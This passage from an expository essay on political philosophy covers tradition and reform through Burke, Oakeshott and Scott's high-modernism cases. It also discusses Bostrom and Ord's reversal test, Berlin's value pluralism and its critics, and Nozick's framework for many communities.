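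An institution's age is better evidence in its favour when people have had more chances to get rid of it. Suppose a good custom always survives, while each generation that examines a harmful one has a one in five chance of dropping it. If every generation examines its customs, a harmful one has only an 11 per cent chance of lasting ten generations (0.8¹⁰), so long survival is good evidence that a custom is not harmful. If nine of the ten generations simply copy their parents, the chance rises to 80 per cent and survival is weak evidence. Burke told people to cherish old prejudices because they are old, but the more people follow that advice, the less they can learn from the age of their customs.

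### Oakeshott's cookery book

In *Rationalism in Politics*, published in the *Cambridge Journal*, the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1947) gave a different reason for distrusting designers. He divided knowledge into two kinds. Technical knowledge is whatever people can put into rules, and they can learn it from a correspondence course and recite it by heart. Falck's critical essay in the *New Left Review*, *Romanticism in Politics*, lists Oakeshott's examples, which include the Highway Code and the contents of cookery books. Practical knowledge is the skill of using the rules, and people learn it only by practising alongside someone who already has it.

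A recipe may tell the cook to fry onions gently until they are soft. Someone who has never cooked doesn't know how gently to fry them or how soft they should be, and a longer recipe would only add more words to interpret. People also cooked before there were recipes, and Oakeshott pointed out in a later lecture that a cookery book summarizes what somebody already knew how to do.

Oakeshott called people rationalists if they believed that technical knowledge is the only kind. In politics, rationalists trust written programmes and expect one that worked in one country to work in another. Argentina's constitution of 1853 followed the American one closely, but the Argentine army overthrew the government six times between 1930 and 1976. The United States had habits that its constitution did not mention, such as losing parties giving up power. Argentina also had deeper economic conflicts, so missing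 habits cannot be the whole explanation.

Hayek argued that planners lack facts that other people have, whereas Oakeshott argued that a rationalist with every fact and a sound programme could still fail because he did not know how to apply it. Trade unionists have long exploited this gap between rules and skill. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), Scott describes the work-to-rule strike, in which employees do only what the regulations require, exactly as written, and production slows drastically. At the machinery maker Caterpillar, workers went back to the engineers' written procedures, knowing that these were slower than the methods they had worked out themselves.

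Oakeshott turned the same criticism on Hayek. He thought *The Road to Serfdom* mattered mainly because it was a doctrine. Both FEE, the Foundation for Economic Education, and The National Interest's *A Skeptical Conservative* quote his remark that "a plan to resist all planning may be better than its opposite" but belongs to the same style of politics. The National Interest adds that Margaret Thatcher took what theory she needed from Hayek for her campaign to convert her party to free markets, and that this campaign was what Oakeshott had condemned. The charge fits Hayek's proposed constitution with two assemblies very well, but it weakens his account of prices much less, because the truth of that account doesn't depend on his style of politics.

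*The Roots of Conservatism*, an essay in the magazine *Dissent*, quotes Oakeshott's claim that politicians learn their skill only by apprenticeship. If he is right, an uncomfortable consequence is that people outside the ruling class, who have never held power, cannot have learned it. Oakeshott accepted this and described rationalism as the politics of the inexperienced. But written rules also break monopolies on knowledge. Scott quotes older seamen among the Bugis, a seafaring people of Indonesia, who remarked that these days anyone can steer with charts and compasses. A party manifesto similarly lets voters who have never met a minister check whether the minister kept a promise.

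### Scott's four conditions

James C. Scott, a political scientist at Yale, asked why so many well-meant state projects had ended in disaster. He found four conditions in the worst cases and thought that all four were necessary for a full disaster:

1. Administrative simplification: officials reorganize land or people so that they can count, tax and manage them from a distance. Scott calls the result "legibility".
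2. High-modernist ideology: planners have an uncritical confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines.
3. An authoritarian state: rulers are willing and able to force the design on people.
4. A weak civil society: the people affected cannot organize to resist.

He begins with forests, where the first condition is easiest to see. From about 1765, officials in Prussia and Saxony were short of wood and wanted a steady income from it. In an early survey, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann's assistants walked through a sample plot with a known number of nails in five colours, one colour for each size of tree, and put a nail in every tree. They then subtracted the leftover nails to find how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians calculated the timber in a standard tree of each size, and foresters could then use tables to estimate the yield of a whole forest.

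Foresters then changed the forests to match the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted a single species, usually Norway spruce, in straight rows of the same age. The first crop, which could take eighty years to mature, grew very well, but production fell by 20 to 30 per cent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first trees had been living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. By removing dead wood and undergrowth, foresters had also removed much of the animal life that helps to renew soil, and pests that specialize in spruce multiplied. Foresters later put up nest boxes for birds that had once lived in hollow trees, and schoolchildren looked after imported ant colonies.

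The fall in production is measured against an exceptionally good first crop, so it does not by itself show that the old forest would have supplied more timber. But peasants lost at once, because the new forests had little of the grazing, food and medicine they had taken from the old ones. The case also raises a problem for Popper, who advised comparing expected with actual results. Uniform forests made experiments easier, since foresters could vary the fertilizer and hold nearly everything else constant. Yet foresters could have compared results in this way for a whole working life without finding anything wrong.

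Forestry meets the last three conditions only in part. The rulers were absolute monarchs, but high modernism was only beginning, and peasants kept grazing animals and taking firewood despite the foresters. Tanzania in the 1970s meets all four more clearly. President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farmers to live in villages, where the state could provide schools, clinics, clean water and tractors. At first he insisted that nobody should have to move. By late 1973 few had moved on the government's terms, and he made living in villages compulsory. Over the next three years officials moved at least 5 million people. They threatened to withhold famine relief from those who refused, and burned many houses so the owners could not return.

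Planners gave the new villages a modern look, with houses in straight lines along main roads, where officials could reach them easily, and rectangular plots of equal size for each family. But about 60 per cent of the villages were on dry land unsuitable for permanent farming. Agricultural officers told farmers to grow one crop per field, although many had good reasons for mixing coffee with bananas and beans. From 1973 to 1975 Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food, at a cost that Nyerere said would have bought a cow for every family in the country. Resettlement was not the only cause, since drought also reduced the harvests in those years.

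Nyerere had little chance of learning this from his officials, who competed to report the largest numbers. He announced that the population living in villages had risen from 2 million in 1973 to 13 million, and took this to mean that about 70 per cent of Tanzanians had moved house. Some had not moved at all, because officials in several regions had relabelled existing settlements as planned villages. The government had also lost its best source of advice, an association of fifteen communal villages that young party members had founded on their own initiative in the remote south-west. Nyerere had held one of them up as a model, but when the villages refused an order to grow tobacco, which they thought unprofitable, the party banned the association in 1968 and seized its property.

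Scott's explanation for the failure is close to Oakeshott's. He uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge that people gain from long experience of particular places. In the 1980s, Ethiopia's military government began a much more brutal resettlement. A typical farmer in the northern region of Tigray grew about fifteen crops a season and knew how each did on each plot. Officials moved many such farmers to lowlands with different soil and rainfall. The anthropologist Jason Clay observed that this turned an expert into an unskilled labourer who depended on the government for food. Hayek would have predicted that the planners would fail to gather the farmers' knowledge, but the move also made that knowledge worthless.

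### How good a test the cases are

The damage in these countries varied roughly as Scott's theory implies. Tanzania's state was fairly weak and its peasants could run away, smuggle or work slowly, and the results were much less deadly than in Ethiopia or under Soviet collectivization. This variation is better evidence for the theory than a list of disasters would be. But Scott chose his main cases because they failed, so he can show that the four conditions were present in several catastrophes, but not how often states meet all four without causing a catastrophe. He himself says that the early land reforms in Bolshevik Russia and revolutionary China, which were also simplifications carried out by authoritarian governments, freed millions of people from near-serfdom.

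Scott also says that high modernism can do good where planners have to bargain with organized citizens. The obvious test was the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American government's programme of dams and regional development in the 1930s. He wrote a chapter on the Authority but cut it to shorten the book, so his argument about democracy is less well supported than his argument about practical knowledge.

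*High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a commentary on Scott's book, describes him as opposing authoritarian rule rather than science. He accepts that central experts do some jobs best, such as controlling epidemics. Soviet collective farms were fairly good at growing wheat, which needs little care before the harvest, but bad at growing fruit and vegetables. Raspberries, for example, need pruning, several pickings by hand and careful packing, so they depend on growers who know the work and care about it.

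Scott does not share Hayek's confidence in markets either. Large companies also want uniform products and obedient workers, although for them "simplification must pay". After the Second World War, a subsidiary of the food company Unilever joined the British colonial government in a plan to clear 3 million acres of Tanganyika (now mainland Tanzania) and grow peanuts. The planners spent nine weeks surveying the land, much of it from the air. When they gave up in 1950, they had cleared less than a tenth of the planned area and harvested fewer peanuts than they had sown.

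His other example is American chicken farming. Companies supply farmers with chicks and feed, and dictate the design of the barn and the daily timetable. The farmer pays for the barn, and after each batch the company can cut the price it pays or end the arrangement. Hayek could answer that the farmer signed a contract, while the Tanzanians faced soldiers. That difference matters a great deal morally but less for the argument about knowledge, because in both cases someone at a distance decides how to farm. Competition should punish a company whose methods fail, but the failure can take decades to show. A company that planted spruce in 1800 would have made money for as long as its founders lived.

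### Whose tradition

Scott's cases show that ignoring practical knowledge does great harm when planners do it, but not that people should keep their traditions, a view Scott denies holding. He says that practical knowledge is often tied to domination, and that conservatives like Oakeshott forget that people who have lived under colonial rule or feudal landlords "may have ample reason to hold the past in contempt".

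An appeal to tradition also does not settle which tradition to follow. In England in 1850, the common law gave a husband his wife's wages, most of her movable goods and control of her land. Judges had upheld this rule for centuries, but they had also treated the protection of property as one of the law's main purposes. A lawyer could have used English tradition equally well to argue for keeping the rule or for abolishing it. Parliament largely abolished it in acts of 1870 and 1882.

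Married women had no part in making the rule, because every judge and legislator was a man. Burke's "bank" of inherited experience therefore left out the people who knew most about the rule's effects. Mary Wollstonecraft had made a similar objection within weeks of the *Reflections*. She wrote that, by Burke's reasoning, nobody should ever abolish the slave trade, because it too was old. Burke wanted the trade to end and had drafted a plan for phasing it out, but his respect for old institutions could not have led him to this view. He needed a separate belief about what nobody may do to another person.

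### The reversal test

Burke puts the burden of proof on reformers. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord argue that it sometimes belongs on the reformers' opponents, because of status quo bias, the mistaken tendency to prefer an arrangement merely because it exists. Their evidence includes a survey of electricity customers in California, some with reliable service and some with much less reliable but cheaper service. About 60 per cent of the first group and 58 per cent of the second preferred the service they already had, while only about 6 per cent of each wanted the other group's.

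The test is to ask anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse whether decreasing it would too. People who say yes must believe that the present level is a local optimum. Few of the possible levels can be local optima, so it would be a lucky coincidence if the actual level were one, and people who believe it is should give a reason. For example, if a parliament sits for at most five years, someone who opposes changing the limit to either four or six has to explain why five is better than both.

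Bostrom and Ord accept several good reasons for keeping a quantity at its present level. The disruption of changing it may outweigh the benefit, which may be why the United States has not gone metric. The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains. Or some process may already have brought the quantity to its best level, as evolution probably has with the size of the human heart. Evolution has not done this for the human love of sugar, which helped people survive when food was scarce and harms them now that it is plentiful. Evolution also favours whatever spreads genes, including some kinds of cruelty, whether or not it makes lives go well.

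Burke's argument is a political version of the answer from evolution, and it is open to the same doubts. A custom that suited a farming village may not suit a city, and some customs last because they benefit the people with the power to change them. The argument succeeds where generations have tried small changes and undone the bad ones, but even then it shows only that the custom is a local optimum.

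In a second version of the test, which deals with costs and risks, a chemical in the water supply slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and people take a safe, permanent gene therapy to make up the loss. Years later the chemical disappears, and everyone is about to become cleverer than people were at the start. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been worth taking even without the poison, because anyone who decides against restoring the poison has already weighed the costs and risks of higher intelligence.

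Both versions of the test need a quantity that can go up or down. They are of little use for deciding whether to abolish a monarchy, because abolition has no obvious opposite. They can reveal a bias towards the status quo, but someone who fails the test learns only that they lack a reason for keeping things as they are, and must still work out which way to move.

### Popper and the unprecedented

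Popper tried to take tradition seriously without deferring to it. In a 1948 lecture, *Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition*, he told an audience of rationalists that Oakeshott's attack was powerful and that they had no adequate answer to it. He also thought highly of Burke, but *Notes on Karl Popper's "Towards a Rational Theory of Tradition"* (2010) records his complaint that Burke ended up an irrationalist. Popper believed that nobody can escape tradition altogether and that people follow most of their traditions without noticing. Once they notice a tradition, he thought, they can examine it and then keep, change or reject it.

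Popper thought traditions useful because they make other people's behaviour predictable and give critics something to work on. Predictability is valuable even when a custom has no other merit. For example, it doesn't matter which side of the road people drive on, as long as they all use the same one. On this reasoning, old customs deserve less credit than Burke gave them. The need for predictability is a reason to prepare people for a change, as Sweden did for four years before it switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in 1967, but it is not a reason to think that the old custom contains hidden wisdom.

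Popper's best example of a tradition is science. Earlier peoples had handed down stories about thunder and the sea. Greek philosophers told stories too, but they invited their listeners to find fault with them and offer better ones. Popper called this habit a second-order tradition because it concerns how people treat the beliefs they inherit. Like Hayek, he thought that social reformers criticize one tradition by drawing on others.

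This distinction helps when people face something without precedent. The accumulated experience that Burke valued doesn't cover what nobody has experienced, and practical skill can be useless in a new setting, as the farmers from Tigray discovered. In 1945 nobody knew how to live with nuclear weapons, and what generals had learned about ordinary bombs was a poor guide. But Americans had an old tradition of civilian control over the army, and in 1946 Congress followed it by putting a civilian commission in charge of the new weapons programme. Traditions about who decides, who may object and how to remove a bad leader can still apply when traditions about what to do offer no guidance. But they work only if someone notices a mistake while there is still time to correct it, and in the spruce forests that took about a century.

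## Value pluralism and the idea of a perfect society

Even with all the practical knowledge that Tanzania's officials lacked, planners would still have needed to know what an ideal society was like. Isaiah Berlin thought that nobody could describe a perfect society correctly, because none is possible even in principle. He made this argument most fully in two essays in *The Crooked Timber of Humanity*, "The Decline of Utopian Ideas in the West" (1978) and "The Pursuit of the Ideal" (1988).

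### Berlin's argument against perfection

Berlin thought that nearly all Western utopias rested on three assumptions, which together he called monism:

1. Every genuine question, including how people should live, has one true answer.
2. There is a reliable way to find these answers, even if nobody has found it yet.
3. The true answers are all compatible and fit together into a single whole.

A utopian designer needs all three assumptions, because a blueprint cannot be based on answers that nobody can find and cannot include all the answers if they conflict. Popper and Hayek mostly attacked the idea that planners could find the answers. Berlin rejected all three assumptions, but he is best known for denying that the answers are compatible.

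Berlin began to doubt the idea of a perfect society when he read Machiavelli, according to *The One and the Many*, a review in First Things. Machiavelli wanted to revive the virtues of republican Rome. He noted that Christian virtues such as humility and the acceptance of suffering would not produce the citizens he wanted, but he did not condemn them. Berlin was shocked to find two admirable moralities that no society could combine.

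A perfect society would fully realize every genuine value. If two genuine values exclude each other by their nature, no society can fully realize both, so no possible society is perfect. This is a stronger claim than that people are too weak or ignorant to reach perfection. Absolute zero is unreachable, but it is a well-defined temperature, and physicists have cooled gases to within a billionth of a degree of it. Berlin thought a perfect society was more like the largest whole number, which nobody can get closer to by counting because there isn't one.

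A utopian might answer that the clashes come from human failings. Justice and mercy, one of Berlin's examples, conflict when a judge has to sentence a guilty person, so they would never conflict in a society without crime. Berlin replied that people can permanently end such conflicts only by changing the values so much that they have abandoned them. This is unconvincing for mercy, since a society is no worse for having nobody to pardon. But some values would clash even among good people. Parents who read to their children every night give them an advantage over other children, so a society can't leave parents entirely free to help their own children and also give every child an equal start.

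Berlin's evidence does not fully support his conclusion that every possible society must sacrifice some goods for others. He appealed to ordinary experience, in which people constantly have to make such sacrifices, but experience cannot rule out a society that avoids them. The political theorist George Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, accepts that he knows of no conclusive argument for pluralism. He calls it a safe bet because philosophers have looked for more than two thousand years without finding a convincing rule that settles every conflict between goods.

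### Conflict, incompatibility and incommensurability

Berlin's argument so far does not rule out a best society, because a society can be the best possible without being perfect. To see what would rule one out, we need to distinguish three ideas that are easy to confuse.

Two values conflict when, in a particular choice, getting more of one means getting less of the other. Many conflicts arise only from circumstances, as in Crowder's example of somebody who does not have time to go to both the library and the cinema on the same day.

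Two values are incompatible when no change of circumstances would let anyone realize both fully. Nobody can combine everything good about being single with everything good about being married, however much time and money they have.

Two values are incommensurable when there is no common measure for ranking them. If happiness were the only thing that mattered, single and married life would still be incompatible, but people could in principle compare them by how much happiness each produced.

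Crowder points out that a monist can admit that values clash and still claim that one formula resolves every clash. A utilitarian, for example, could recommend whichever society produced the most happiness. That society would lack some good things, but a planner could still aim at it. Berlin therefore has to show that values are incommensurable as well as incompatible to rule out a single best society.

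Berlin applied the idea of incommensurability to values, while later philosophers have mostly applied it to options, such as careers or whole societies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Incommensurable values do not always produce incommensurable options, because a society with more liberty and more equality than another is better in both respects.

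### The small-improvement argument

In 1986 the philosopher Joseph Raz gave an example to show that two options can fail to be equally good even when neither is better. Suppose someone could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career, say an extra £1,000 a year, would make law the better choice. But it doesn't seem to, so the careers were not equal to begin with.

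Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts it but denies that the careers are therefore incomparable. She thinks they stand in a fourth relation, being "on a par". Her other argument compares Mozart with Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with one who is plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable to him. Chang thinks that one small difference in talent cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. This argument is open to the suspicion that similar reasoning would show that nobody goes bald, since losing one hair never makes the difference.

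Some philosophers reject the small-improvement argument. They may say that one career really is better but we don't know enough to tell which. Others, including John Broome, think "better" is vague, like "bald", so it is neither true nor false that law is better than music.

These disagreements matter less for utopian design than for the theory of value. If societies are on a par, or if it is indeterminate which is better, a planner cannot identify one as the best. There is a best society to look for only if the problem is ignorance, and the planner would still need a way to find it.

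### Four societies

Suppose we give four societies invented scores from 0 to 10 for liberty and equality. The last three columns combine these scores in three ways.

| Society | Liberty | Equality | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 13 | 36 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 13 | 36 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 36 | 6 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 8 | 15 | 3 |

D has less liberty and less equality than either A or C, so anyone who cares about both values should reject it, whatever weight they give each. But among A, B and C, more liberty always comes with less equality, so we cannot rank them by their scores alone.

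Combining the scores does not solve the problem. If we add them, A and B tie for first. Giving liberty more than half the weight puts A first, and giving it less puts B first. If we multiply the scores, A, B and C all tie. If we judge each society by its lower score, C wins. A monist believes that one of these formulas, or some other, is correct, while a pluralist believes that choosing a formula already means deciding how much liberty matters compared with equality, which is the question the formula was supposed to answer.

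The table treats liberty as a single quantity, although freedom of speech can conflict with the freedom to live without harassment. It also presents the scores as if people agreed on them. Adding the scores makes sense only if a point of liberty is worth as much as a point of equality. The case against D does not depend on that equivalence, because it uses only how the societies rank on each value.

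D is worse in every respect only if there are just two values. If safety were a third and D were much safer than the others, this would no longer be true. Suppose that societies' scores on different values were unrelated. With two values, the chance that one of any two societies was better on both would be 1 in 2. With ten values, the chance that one was better on all of them would be only 1 in 512. Pluralists who could condemn a society only for being worse in every respect would therefore hardly ever condemn one. Berlin also called some societies worse because they violate values nearly everyone shares.

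Amartya Sen distinguished optimizing, which means choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximizing, which means choosing one that is not worse than any other. When no option is best, people cannot optimize, but they can still maximize, and may have several options to choose from.

A series of such choices can still go wrong. Suppose that one government moves a country from A to a society that scores 4 on liberty and 8 on equality, and the next moves it to one that scores 8 on liberty and 3 on equality. Neither new society is worse than the one before it, but the country ends up with less liberty and less equality than it started with. Popper's reformer, who compares each result only with the situation just before the reform, would not notice this loss. One remedy is to compare each proposal with all the country's earlier situations as well, which is hard when different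 parties made the earlier choices.

### Dworkin's reply

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that conflicts between liberty and equality came from misunderstanding those values. Blum lists him among the few contemporary philosophers who defend value monism. Dworkin argued that true values support one another, but he did not reduce them all to one. The title of his main book on the subject, *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), refers to Berlin's essay about foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing.

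Berlin understood liberty as freedom from interference by other people, so even a law against murder reduces it. Dworkin replied in a 2001 essay that a man forbidden to kill his critics has lost nothing he could reasonably complain about. He argued that if liberty is valuable, we should define it so that losing it is always a real loss. He proposed that liberty is the freedom to do as you like with what is rightfully yours, as long as you respect other people's rights. A fair tax does not reduce liberty on this definition, because the money was never rightfully the taxpayer's. Dworkin applied the same method to private life. Honesty and kindness seem to conflict when a colleague asks for your opinion of a bad draft, but thinking harder about what each requires may show that they don't.

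Dworkin's definition would change the table if B scored only 4 on liberty because of its high taxes. Its score might then rise to 9, which would make B at least as good as every other society on both counts. If B scored 4 because it censored newspapers, the score would stay the same. Dworkin therefore has to defend his reply separately for each conflict, and he must also say what rightfully belongs to whom. The argument over how much liberty to give up for equality will then become an argument over who is entitled to what. The method also seems less suited to conflicts between ways of life, because no definition of courage or humility will let one person be both a Roman general and a hermit.

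Pluralists sometimes cite regret as evidence against this kind of harmony. Crowder argues that if a correct rule settled every conflict, people could follow it without regret, yet they feel a real loss even when they are sure they chose well. The philosopher James Griffin argued instead that people feel regret because some losses are irreplaceable. Someone who prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate. Regret is therefore good evidence that there is more than one kind of good, but not that we have no way to rank them.

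### Whether some balance is best

Another objection is that, even though liberty and equality conflict, some mixture of them might be better than all the others. Berlin himself recommended compromise and what he called a "precarious equilibrium". He also wrote that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering, which sounds like a ranking of values.

In *Pluralism and Liberalism*, Berlin and Williams (1994) explain how pluralists can rank values in particular cases. They deny that either justice or loyalty always matters more, but think reasonable people can discuss which matters more in a given situation and may come to agree. Crowder illustrates this with a judge, who should put justice first at a trial, and a parent, who may put loyalty first at a child's football match.

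This reply makes pluralism more believable but weakens it as an objection to utopias. If there can be a right answer in a particular situation, then C might be the best society for one country at one time, even though no society is ideal for all times and places. Pluralism in this form is a stronger objection to long-term plans than to short-term ones. A blueprint that takes sixty years to carry out uses the weights that seemed right at the start, and people who have since become richer or lived through a war may reasonably weigh liberty and security differently. A utopian could revise the blueprint as circumstances change, but would then give up the determination to hold to one aim until the work is finished.

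Berlin sometimes wrote as if people could only choose arbitrarily between incommensurable values. That view would strengthen his objection to an ideal for any particular country, but it would leave him with no reason to prefer his own compromises.

### The charge of relativism

First Things objects that if several moralities are true and people must simply choose among them, "true" seems to mean no more than "true for you" or "true for me". The philosopher Leo Strauss and the historian Arnaldo Momigliano had made similar charges of relativism decades earlier. The charge matters here because a relativist could not call any society worse than another.

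Berlin answered that a relativist treats moral differences like a preference for black or white coffee, where neither person can understand the other's taste. He thought pluralists can understand why people in other cultures pursue the values they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Berlin points out that this is a poor way to distinguish the two, because somebody who drinks white coffee can easily understand a preference for black.

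Berlin's better answer was that people nearly everywhere share some values, and that these are enough to condemn slavery, ritual murder and the Nazi gas chambers. Crowder separates this shared core from what Berlin called the "human horizon", which contains everything people do for reasons that others can understand. Human sacrifice is inside the horizon, since we can see why frightened people might offer a life to their gods, but arguably outside the core.

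Berlin never explained clearly why the core values are objective. He sometimes described values as human creations and sometimes derived them from human nature. This is a gap in his theory, but monists face the same problem, because whether there are many values or one is a separate question from whether values are objective. Someone who believed that only pleasure mattered, for example, would still have to explain what made that true.

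### Whether pluralism supports liberalism

Berlin thought pluralism gave people a reason to be liberals. Rulers often justify taking a choice away from people by saying they would choose wrongly, but this justification fails when several choices are equally reasonable.

However, this argument needs another premise. If law and music are incommensurable careers, a government that makes everyone study law has not forced anyone into a worse career. It has done wrong only if it matters that people choose for themselves, which pluralism alone does not establish. In *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*, Richard Arneson similarly denies that incommensurability is a reason to tolerate different ways of life.

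The British philosopher John Gray went further in the 1990s, arguing that pluralism undermines liberalism. Liberals give certain values, such as individual liberty, priority in politics generally. But if values are incommensurable, Gray argued, nobody can show that this priority is better than a socialist's or a conservative's. Liberalism would then be one way of life among others, and societies with different traditions would not be obliged to adopt it. In terms of the table, a liberal who prefers A cannot prove that the inhabitants of B are mistaken.

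Crowder also once argued that pluralism gives liberalism no support. Berlin and Williams wrote their 1994 article in reply to him, and he later became one of the main defenders of the view that it does. In *John Gray's Pluralist Critique of Liberalism*, Crowder (1998) grants that Gray's objection works against some traditional defences of liberalism but argues that it fails against more recent ones.

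His own defence, as he set it out in 2017, starts from the idea that pluralists should take every genuine value seriously and neglect one only for a good reason. They should therefore favour institutions that let people pursue as many values as possible, and liberal institutions seem to do this best. People who have to choose among incommensurable values also need to think for themselves, so a liberal society should encourage personal autonomy. One difficulty is that some ways of life survive only where everyone nearby shares them. A village's shared faith may not last once its children can easily choose another, so a liberal society makes room for some values but loses others.

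Crowder now thinks that pluralism justifies liberalism only under modern conditions. He relies on the political scientist Christian Welzel, who argues that people give more weight to freedom once they no longer have to struggle for survival. Crowder therefore expects prosperous but illiberal East Asian states to change. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies in the late 1980s and 1990s as they grew richer. But Singapore is richer than either, and the same party has governed it since 1959.

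William Galston, an American political theorist, defends a liberalism based on tolerance. According to a review of his book *Liberal Pluralism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks pluralism supports this kind of liberalism and undermines the kind based on liberty. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school at about 14, two years earlier than state law permitted. Liberals who value tolerance most have a reason to approve, because the parents believed that high school would destroy their way of life, while those who value autonomy most have a reason to object, because children who leave early learn less about the other lives they could lead. Both can be pluralists, but they disagree about whether a community's survival should count for more than a child's chance to leave it.

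## Nozick's framework for many communities

Liberals who disagree about whether Amish parents may take their children out of school early are arguing about the rules of a single society. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) proposed instead that people who weigh values differently should live in different communities under a minimal state. The first two parts of the book defend this state, which only protects people from force, theft and fraud and enforces their contracts. Nozick admitted that this ideal is not inspiring. In the third part he tried to show, without relying on his earlier claims about rights, that utopians should want it anyway.

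Nozick began with how much people differ. He listed three dozen people, including Moses, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Gandhi and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asked which society would be best for them all. That society would have to be urban or rural, luxurious or austere, and it would need one policy on marriage, religion and bringing up children. He found it incredible that one set of answers could suit everyone. His argument doesn't depend on Berlin's value pluralism, because even if each person has one objectively best life, those lives may be too different to fit into one community.

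### Worlds that people can leave

Nozick used a thought experiment to work out what a society that is best for each of its members would be like:

1. You imagine a world and the people you would like to share it with, and it comes into existence.
2. Everyone in that world has the same power, so they can stay or leave for worlds of their own.
3. People go on creating and leaving worlds in this way.
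4. A world is stable if everyone in it chooses to stay.

In Nozick's framework, a world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world that they would prefer. Nozick called a world that everyone may leave an "association" and one that some people may not leave an "east-berlin".

Exploiters cannot hold an association together. Suppose you imagine a kingdom in which nine farmers each grow ten sacks of grain and you, the king, take four from each. The farmers would be better off in the same world without you, so they leave for that one. More generally, an association is unstable if any group within it would do better alone. Now suppose you are a doctor whose care lets each farmer grow eleven sacks instead of ten. The farmers would pay you up to nine sacks in total, and people in other worlds who want a doctor would bid against them until you received all nine. Nozick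 concluded that people in stable associations get what they contribute, unless everyone there accepts a different rule, such as equal shares.

Nozick did not allow people to imagine a world of farmers whose greatest wish is to serve them, because a world of contented slaves would otherwise be stable. He also admitted that he had not proved that stable worlds exist. For example, if a community of *n* people produces *n*² units of well-being and divides them equally, each person gets *n* units. Everyone then keeps leaving for a larger community, and no community lasts.

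### Where real communities fall short

Nozick called the real counterpart of these worlds the framework, a country of many communities that people can join if the members accept them and leave if they wish. He listed four ways it falls short of the model. People cannot create the companions they want, so a community may never find enough members. Communities can harm one another. Finding a better community and moving there takes time and money. Some communities will keep their members ignorant of the alternatives.

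Nozick knew Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem, and he conceded that a close approximation to the model might be worse than something quite unlike it. He thought he had made a case for the framework but not established it.

The difficulty of moving is especially damaging to Nozick's framework, as Ralf Bader explains in *The framework for utopia*. In Nozick's model, people stay in a community only because they can think of nothing better, but in real life they may stay because leaving is too hard. About 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults. Perhaps the life suits them, or perhaps it is hard to start again with eight years of schooling, away from nearly everyone they know. We cannot tell which from the figure alone. Bader therefore counts a stable community as a utopia only if its members would stay even if they were free to leave and moving involved no expense or hardship.

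### Filters instead of designs

In his other main argument, Nozick assumes, contrary to his own view, that one kind of society is best for everyone, and asks how people could find it. They could use a design device, which means working out what the best society is like and then building it, or a filter device, which means generating many candidates and eliminating the bad ones. In his framework, anyone may found a community, and people filter the communities by deciding whether to join, change or leave them.

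A filter requires less knowledge than a design. A mother who cannot describe the ideal school can still tell that her son's school makes him miserable, and she can act on that without explaining it to a planner. Filtering is therefore a good answer to the knowledge problem, and Nozick credited Hayek with describing a similar filter. Founders may still design a community in as much detail as they like, provided they can persuade people to live in it. Later founders can copy whatever worked. They can also revive a rejected idea when circumstances change, which biological evolution cannot easily do. Nozick insisted that people had to try the ideas in practice, not just simulate them on a computer.

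Having many communities also makes it less likely that everyone will get stuck at the same local optimum. Suppose that small improvements lead to the best arrangement from only one starting point in twenty. A single society then has a 5 per cent chance of reaching it. If fifty communities start independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The others still have to recognize its success and be able to copy it.

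The framework seems to deal with pluralism just as neatly, because people who care most about liberty and people who care most about equality can live in separate communities, and nobody has to find the correct weights. But a free right to leave makes equality much harder to maintain. If five people earn £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £100,000 and share everything equally, each gets £40,000. If the highest earner leaves, the share falls to £25,000. The members earning £30,000 and £40,000 can then gain by leaving too, and if they do, the last two get £15,000 each. The group will hold together only if its higher earners care more about equal sharing than about the money they would gain by leaving.

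Nozick gave the kibbutzim, Israel's communal settlements, as one example of the communities people might form. For decades they paid all their members equally. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that better-educated members were more likely to leave, and that collective property helped to keep people from leaving because those who left took almost nothing with them. Most kibbutzim have introduced unequal pay since the 1990s. Their equality had lasted partly because leaving was expensive, so its survival was weak evidence that everyone was content.

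### Poverty, childhood and harm to neighbours

People are often least able to leave the communities they have most reason to leave. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, lists women, children, gay people, members of lower castes and the poor among the members whom cultural minorities can oppress. Suppose a woman would be £2,000 a year better off in another community and moving would cost her £3,000. She would recover the cost in eighteen months, but if she has no savings and nobody will lend to her, she stays, and her staying counts in the filter as satisfaction. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, argue that people need the means to leave as well as a right to leave without interference.

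A state could pay for people to move between communities. Bader notes that a larger state might bring people closer to utopia by reducing the costs of moving, although whether it would is an empirical question. But Nozick's minimal state is not allowed to tax some people to help others. His utopian argument therefore gives some support to a bigger government than his theory of rights allows.

Contracts also bring Nozick's theory of rights into conflict with the aim of letting everyone live where they would most like to. If someone has promised to stay in a community for ten years and now hates it, that aim implies they should be free to go, but under the theory the community may hold them to the promise. Nozick even thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery.

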